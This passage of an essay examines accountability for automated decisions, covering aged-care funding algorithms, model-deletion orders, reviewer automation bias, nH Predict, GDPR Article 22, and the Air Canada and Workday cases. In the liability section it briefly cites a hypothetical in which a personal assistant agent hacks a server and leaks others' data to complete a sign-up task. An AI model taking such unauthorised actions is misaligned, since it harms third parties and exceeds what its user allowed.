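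The other change let assessors correct mistakes in a completed assessment. Previously, the only remedy for a wrong entry was a formal review lasting up to 90 days, according to HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). If the corrected answers produce a different funding level, the assessor's manager chooses between the two results. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* adds that delegates can see both. The change is useful for correcting genuine mistakes, but it could also tempt an assessor who thinks the level is too low to adjust the answers until it rises. That might help the person being assessed, but the records would make a faulty rule look accurate.

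The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. He found that the department had run the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department merely "noted" this recommendation.

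Several of the Ombudsman's findings concern the earlier steps of correction. The department made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). The department pointed to 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but according to the Ombudsman, both the trials and the consultations dated from before the current version of the tool and the current law. On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. The Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy. So, almost a year after the launch, there was still no public estimate of how many people had received the wrong level.

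The department defends the tool on the grounds that money is limited and standard rules share it out consistently. That argument deserves some weight, given how widely asylum decisions varied between judges in the same building. If every assessor could override the algorithm, two people with the same needs might again get different amounts, and assessors would probably raise levels more often than they lowered them. The department could limit this by requiring written reasons for each override and checking for assessors whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. Engineers could also use the written reasons to learn which rules fail most often, which they can't do while overrides are banned.

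On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). As Liao describes it, the bill would also give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong, making it one of the few proposals that deal with past cases. The bill had not become law when the Ombudsman reported. In July the government instead announced that assessors could refer apparent errors to the department, but the Ombudsman doubted this was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and to publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year.

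The same month, the government promised a framework for automated decisions across all federal agencies, with the Attorney-General in charge. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the announcement by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, gives no deadline. The law scholar Henry Fraser points out that the royal commission on Robodebt had recommended in July 2023 that such decisions be regulated. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill that would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and offer a fast review. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she objects that the government's remedy covers only aged care, and only results that are "clearly incorrect".

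The delay arose because assessors could see results they thought were wrong but had no power to change them, and the people with that power had committed themselves to the algorithm and a limited budget. Churn and the difficulty of unlearning did not contribute to the delay.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can sometimes force a correction that an organisation is unwilling to make. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and every face-recognition model it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 WW,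 formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and had to destroy any algorithms built from that data.

Besides correcting the problem, these orders make the company lose what it spent on the model and any advantage it gained from the data. They also avoid the technical problem of unlearning, because the company discards the whole model. In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the trace that deleted data leave in a model an "algorithmic shadow". She thinks that destroying the model can remove this trace, but warns that such orders could hurt small companies much more than large ones. How much a company loses also depends on timing. By the time it settled, Everalbum had closed the app, renamed itself Paravision and, it said, released a newer model that used none of Ever's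 photos.

The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid concerned wrong decisions, whereas the Everalbum and WW cases concerned how the companies had obtained their data. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In one five-day period, it generated more than 900 alerts for one person's picture in more than 130 shops across the country. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years earlier, and the settlement gave no money to the people its staff had wrongly followed or accused.

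The FTC has continued to seek such orders. In February 2024 it required the antivirus company Avast to pay $16.5 million and delete the browsing records Avast had given a subsidiary, along with any algorithms the subsidiary had derived from them. In December 2024 the FTC proposed that Gravy Analytics, which sold data about people's movements, delete its historical location data and the products made from it.

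Deletion works best when people can do without the software. Rite Aid's customers lost nothing when the cameras stopped matching faces. Deleting Australia's aged-care algorithm would be much riskier, because delegates currently have no other lawful way to set a funding level. Parliament would first have to give somebody the power to decide cases, and about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

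## Human reviewers and the blame for automated decisions

Organisations that distrust a model rarely delete it, and more often assign someone to approve or override its output. If the housing office does this, each refusal has a named caseworker who can explain it to the tenant and defend it before a tribunal. This closes the responsibility gap only if the caseworker had a realistic chance of noticing and stopping a wrong refusal.

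### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the model gives a tenant a score of 0.3 and recommends a refusal, which a caseworker has to confirm or reject. To judge the recommendation, she needs to see the tenant's file and the facts that lowered the score, and to know roughly how often the model is wrong about similar tenants. She also needs enough time. With 80 cases in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes for each, but comparing the recorded arrears with bank statements might take twenty. Finally, she must be able to decide the case without the model, a skill she may lose if she hasn't used it for years. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, recommends that reviewers regularly practise without the AI.

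It is unfair to blame even a well-informed reviewer for an outcome she has no authority to change. Australia's aged-care delegates lack that authority. A reviewer must also be able to disagree with the model without suffering for it. If overriding the model takes a two-page memo and a meeting with her manager, while agreeing takes one click, she has formal authority but has to do extra work each time she uses it.

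Some of this shows up in the office's records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. Suppose 5 per cent of the model's refusals are wrong and the caseworker has reviewed 400 of them, including about 20 wrong ones. If she had a one-in-two chance of catching each error, the probability that she would override none of the 400 is 0.975⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000. A record with no overrides is therefore strong evidence that she isn't checking, or that something stops her from acting on what she finds.

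But ten overrides wouldn't prove that she reversed the right refusals. The office could test this by slipping files with known errors into her queue and counting how many she catches. It could also have her write down her decision before she sees the model's, which would show how often the two differ and keep the score from influencing her first impression.

Careful review takes a lot of staff time. At six minutes each, 400 reviews take 40 hours, and at twenty minutes each they take about 133 hours. An office that bought the model to save staff time has a reason to prefer the shorter review.

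### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on people who supervise machines. They found that people check too little mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. Automation bias also affects both groups, even when they work in teams. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent this bias, though holding students accountable for their accuracy has reduced it in some experiments.

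An experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993 suggests that a dependable machine can make its supervisors worse at noticing its failures. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied from one period to the next, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. A caseworker who reviews refusals between phone calls, using a model that is right 19 times out of 20, is in much the same position as the participants who did worst.

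In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants chose the favoured applicants up to 90 per cent of the time, although they were free to ignore the advice.

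Professional knowledge doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

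A score can also affect some people more than others. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files with and without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions, because participants anchored on the number. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can redirect a reviewer's attention and confidence even when she has legal authority over the final decision.

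People can also trust a machine too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts, even though it still did better than the human forecaster. So the housing office shouldn't simply reward overrides, because a caseworker who reverses 30 sound decisions to catch one bad one may leave tenants worse off than one who approves every decision.

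It is hard to say how large these effects are in real offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Wilson's participants had no applicants to meet and no employer to satisfy. A real recruiter might be more careful than they were, or might be less careful when there are many applications to read and little time.

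In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Drawing on this kind of evidence, he argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view the policies are worse than useless, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm those algorithms cause. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the proposal.

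The case of Australia's aged-care system is compatible with Green's argument. An override would have let staff there change results they thought were wrong, but it would not have been evidence that they noticed most errors. Green objects to agencies that treat an override as such evidence. The housing office should probably give its caseworkers an override and still have to show, with planted errors or a sample of second reviews, how many wrong refusals they miss.

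### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies that built it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. They pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of why they were blamed. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, and no certification covered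 the interaction between autopilot and crew, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to fault.

The pilots did make serious mistakes, and a person in a moral crumple zone needn't be innocent. The unfairness is that they bear too much of the blame compared with the people who designed the situation. One test is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have failed too. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of a chatbot that recommends medicines a patient shouldn't take. If the hospital has made a nurse responsible for checking the chatbot's advice, people will blame the nurse for missing the error. If most nurses with that workload would have missed it, the hospital chose who would take the blame when it assigned the check.

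Outsiders seem inclined to blame the human in such cases. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judged errors made jointly by two team members. They held a human more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human doing the same task. In the study about hacking bank accounts, people blamed the AI system more than its user, but there the AI itself chose the crime, whereas a reviewer shares the task and could, at least in theory, have prevented the mistake.

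Following a machine's advice may also be a weaker excuse than following a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could use points worth real money to punish people who had received advice before making a decision. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI system or a human, but rated those who followed human advice as less responsible than those who followed AI advice. A caseworker who refuses an application because a manager said to may therefore get more sympathy than one who refuses it because of a low score.

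People in a reviewer's position don't necessarily shift responsibility to those who limited their choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, with six possible actions in each. Some had a decision aid that restricted which actions they could take, and the aid was sometimes wrong. The restriction didn't change how responsible participants thought the AI or its developer was.

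Sometimes even the extent of the human role is in dispute. The US military used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help select targets in the 2026 war on Iran, during which a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear whether anyone who approved the strike had the information or the time to catch the error.

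### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns reviewers who were qualified and formally in charge. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public insurance for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of members who recover in a nursing home after a hospital stay. A program called nH Predict uses a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long each patient will need to stay in the nursing home.

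Ross and Herman reported on the naviHealth program for the health news site STAT in November 2023. Case managers, typically nurses or therapists, ran the algorithm, collected the medical records and recommended whether to extend a stay or stop paying for it. A naviHealth physician made the final decision. But internal documents showed that in 2022 the company set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

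The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer than projected if others left earlier. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. A case manager who let one patient stay five days longer than projected would have to get the other nine out a total of four days early.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including one for length of stay. She blamed the missed deadlines on her caseload. Another case manager, whose caseload of 27 patients rose to 40 in one week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Supervisors also tracked how many of each case manager's patients appealed. If a nursing home thought a patient wasn't ready to leave, one training document suggested replying that the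 projection was based on similar patients around the country and asking why this patient would be any different.

If this reporting is right, case managers had the competence and most of the information that a reviewer needs, but they were short of time and could suffer for disagreeing. They also took much of the families' anger. Lynch said some relatives screamed at her, and she got used to telling families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision.

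UnitedHealth denies using the tool to deny care or giving staff incentives to do so. It told Ross and Herman that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that managers didn't apply it to individual patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve care but can't deny it. It states that only physicians can deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It describes the program as a way to plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time.

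The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The company says care coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, though the coordinators make the final decision on the dates. At each review the coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. A physician who never sees the projection may therefore be reviewing a case because of it, using records collected by someone whose performance depends on it. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and there are about 122 physicians. Physicians could decide every referred case conscientiously, and the algorithm could still strongly influence which patients lose their coverage and when.

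The lawsuit that patients and their families filed in November 2023 may not settle whether that happened. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims based on the insurance contract continue. The plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions, and the remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept that promise when it allegedly used AI.

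The plaintiffs then asked for internal records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to hand over performance evaluations, pay criteria and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about this kind of care. It also covers documents from the company's internal AI review board. It does not require the company to produce the program's data, rules or source code, which the magistrate judge did not think relevant to the contract claims. This seems a sensible way to investigate a human reviewer, because only the personnel records can show what happened to a coordinator who thought 17 days was too short, while the code can show how nH Predict arrived at that figure.

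The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from the new management's, because both started at the same time. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, so the parties were still preparing their cases three years after the first complaint.

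Medicare's regulator told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but that they can't end coverage on the prediction alone and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. This requirement rules out fully automatic denials, but it is less helpful when the clinician works for a company that rewards agreement with the prediction.

### Where European law draws the line

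Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the legal position of a decision depends on whether a human took part in making it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

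If a single human click meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated, the housing office could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click. National Law Review advises businesses that a nominal review, or routine approval of whatever the system recommends, is unlikely to be enough. The reviewer needs adequate information and authority, and must be able to depart from the recommendation.

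In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against another way of avoiding responsibility for automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained the general method but kept the details secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions while it only supplied scores. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

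Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 by not making the decision itself, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling therefore makes it harder for each party to blame the other. If the housing office's vendor calculated the scores and caseworkers refused practically everyone below 0.5, the vendor could be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signed each letter.

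The court did not define "strongly" in its judgment. A lender that follows the score 99 per cent of the time may be deferring to it, or may have checked every file and found that the score was usually right. It is impossible to tell which from the agreement rate alone, which is another reason to plant errors or have reviewers decide before they see the score.

In a much simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for the way it cut off drivers between 2018 and 2022. The fine, announced on 21 August 2026, is the largest so far for automated decisions. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group, and the Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The French regulator, CNIL, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that software suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently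 removed drivers with low customer ratings, without any human involvement. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that its policies include human review and a chance to object. It also says few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it can't show how many people lost income over the whole period. But it helps explain why Uber calls the fine disproportionate, since the authority calculated the fine from the company's worldwide turnover. PPC Land (2026) puts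 the fine at about 1.85 per cent of turnover, with a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

According to PPC Land, Uber has appealed, and the authority accepts that the company has since stopped the practice. Uber was still contesting fines from 2023 and 2024 that arose from the same group of drivers, so a final result may take years.

Because the authority found no human involvement, it didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. UnitedHealth's arrangement would be a far harder case under Article 22, since a physician signs every denial. The Dutch authority has begun to address such cases in draft guidance, which it opened for consultation in March 2025. The draft requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when warranted. The EU's AI Act will also require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and managing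 workers, but those duties don't apply until 2 December 2027.

Article 22 may change before then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an organisation can decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to employ reviewers who only click to approve the software's decisions, which might spare some reviewers from taking the blame. But people like the Uber drivers would have a weaker claim to a human review before they lost their income.

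## Holding organisations liable for what their systems decide

A human review can reverse a wrong refusal, but the refusal may already have cost the tenant money. Consider the tenant whom the housing office refused over a debt she had repaid years ago, and suppose its model treats everyone's old debts as current. She wins the missed payments on appeal, but by then she has had to move and has lost £3,000 in removal costs and a forfeited deposit. Liability law determines whether anyone has to compensate her for that £3,000.

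Criminal courts usually have to find that a defendant intended the harm or knew about the risk, but civil courts can often order compensation without finding either. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe three grounds for making someone pay: they were at fault, they could have prevented the harm, or they benefited from the activity that caused it. An organisation can meet any of these conditions regardless of how its software works internally.

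When a rule depends on someone's state of mind, a court can consider what the people behind the program were thinking. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a glitch led trading software to make cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had intended. This worked because the program did exactly what its code specified, but it would be harder with an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

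### One refusal under four rules

To win a negligence claim, the tenant would have to prove that the office owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her loss. Her case is strong if a simple test on tenants with repaid debts would have exposed the fault, and weak if the error appears only with a combination of facts that no sensible tester would have tried.

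The tenant has to show that the office could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not this exact error, and it is easy to foresee that a wrongly refused tenant may lose her home. Even this generous test can be hard to meet when an agent causes the harm. In an example from The Business Times, a user tells a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's information.

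A public office may not be liable for negligence even if it was careless. In the late-1980s case *Jones v Department of Employment*, a man was refused unemployment benefit, won his appeal, and then sued over the original refusal. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim, largely because Parliament had already provided the appeal as a remedy. By that reasoning, the tenant would get her missed payments but not the £3,000.

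Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a caseworker carelessly ignored a bank statement that showed the repayment, and the law allows a claim for that carelessness, the office has to pay. But if the caseworker, the director and the engineers all acted reasonably, the office isn't vicariously liable, because no employee did anything wrong. An error by the model doesn't change this, because courts don't treat software as an employee capable of negligence.

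Strict liability applies even when no one was careless. Many legal systems impose it on dangerous activities such as blasting. A legislature could also impose it on any office that uses software to refuse people. A tenant who was refused money, for example, would then have to prove only that she was entitled to it and that the refusal caused her loss. Without such a law, she generally can't make this claim.

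Product liability applies to the maker of a defective product, which here would be the vendor. The person harmed has to prove the defect and the damage it caused, but usually not that the maker was careless. These laws mostly cover injuries and damaged property, so they probably wouldn't cover the tenant's lost deposit. However, Turner and Richardson (1999) explain that American law holds makers strictly liable only for manufacturing faults, where one item departs from its design, and judges the design itself by a standard based on negligence. The error that caused the debt to be misread is in every copy of the vendor's model, so it looks like a design fault.

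### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers create. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, considers how machine learning has changed those barriers. The four kinds of liability differ in how well they overcome each one.

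So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused a harm, a barrier Nissenbaum called "many hands". Machine learning adds more people, who frame the problem, collect the data, and choose, train and monitor the model, and many teams start from a model already trained by a large technology company. Vicarious liability helps within a single organisation, because the tenant can claim against the office instead of a caseworker with little money, but it doesn't help her if the vendor made the mistake. Strict liability removes the barrier completely if the law names one party who has to pay. Custers and colleagues suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. This would give the office and the vendor a reason to keep good records, but Custers and colleagues accept that it might discourage innovation.

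Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because even a well-made model gets some cases wrong. If a program that promises to detect skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy does so, its developers can say they expected it to miss some tumours. Negligence law accepts this excuse unless reasonable care would have prevented the error, although the standard of care should rise as testing tools improve. Product liability law may not treat a model that works as advertised as defective. The excuse fails under strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone could have avoided the error.

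People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. A company may also blame randomness in training, although its developers chose to use a random process. All four rules overcome this barrier because the defendant must be a person or an organisation, but a company can still blame a human instead. Cooper and colleagues mention that accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot led to claims that drivers had misused it.

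The fourth barrier is "ownership without liability". Software companies claim strong property rights in their products and use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the harm those products do. A disclaimer in the vendor's contract with the housing office doesn't bind the tenant, who never signed it. Some product liability laws, including the European Union's, also forbid producers to exclude their liability to injured people. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because vendors cite them when refusing independent audits and none of the four rules in itself gives the tenant access to the model.

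Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from the victims to those best able to prevent it. This is a good argument for compensating the tenant, but strict liability would not oblige anyone to explain the refusal to her.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

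In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would also have covered wrong advice from a human employee. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

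He decided the case under negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements on which someone reasonably relies. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, but the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page was enough for him to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care. On these facts the result was close to strict liability, though a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better.

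Moffatt said an Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. The airline was in the best position to know the real fare but offered no other figure, so Rivers accepted $380 when calculating damages. He awarded $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. In a note to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The conclusion still seems right, and it would apply easily to a housing-office agent that told a tenant the wrong deadline. It would help less with a wrong refusal, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, whereas a refused tenant typically has only a letter and can't see how the model reached her score.

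Some legislators want to rule out arguments like the airline's. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Workday and the employers who use it

Air Canada ran its own chatbot, but many organisations buy their decision software from a vendor. Workday supplies hiring software that can compare applicants with a job's requirements. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40.

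His claims rely on disparate impact, the rule that a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately screens out a protected group without adequate justification. The rule doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate, so a court can apply it to software. But the federal laws are aimed mainly at employers, and Workday says that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions.

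In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) explains that she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. She contrasted Workday's alleged role in rejecting applicants with that of a spreadsheet. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her concern that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing hiring decisions to someone else or to artificial intelligence.

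Before that ruling, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court had asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. If the employers knew nothing about the filter, it would be hard to show that they had discriminated deliberately. Only the vendor would have intended the result, and it would not be liable if the law applied only to employers.

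In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not just existing employees, could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June she also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she reasoned a vendor is directly liable in California for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools used signs such as medical leave as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

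If other courts follow the June ruling, vendors and employers will find it harder to escape liability by blaming each other. Custers and colleagues count this kind of blame-shifting as one of four liability gaps. The other three are cases where nobody is liable, where the wrong person is liable, and where defendants rely on whichever body of law suits them best.

The rulings don't establish that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a court ruling on a motion to dismiss decides whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they alleged were true. Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools consider only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring.

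The case is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked the court to let them do so, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

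Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This raises a fair doubt about whether the software caused particular rejections. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so the comparison can't show that the features were harmless. Showing that would require comparing success rates between groups of similar applicants, with and without the software.

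Montgomery notes that Air Canada blamed the machine while Workday blames the humans, and treats both as ways for an institution to avoid responsibility. This describes the incentive well, but Workday has the stronger argument because its customers choose how to use its tools, whereas Air Canada controlled its chatbot. Those choices are a good reason to hold the customers liable too, but a weaker reason to excuse Workday for whatever part it played.

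### The European rules

European law has made it easier to sue software companies, but mainly for harms other than a wrong decision. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the definition of a product now includes software. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this start date, which was a day later in the first published version.

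The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant has three years to sue after learning about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

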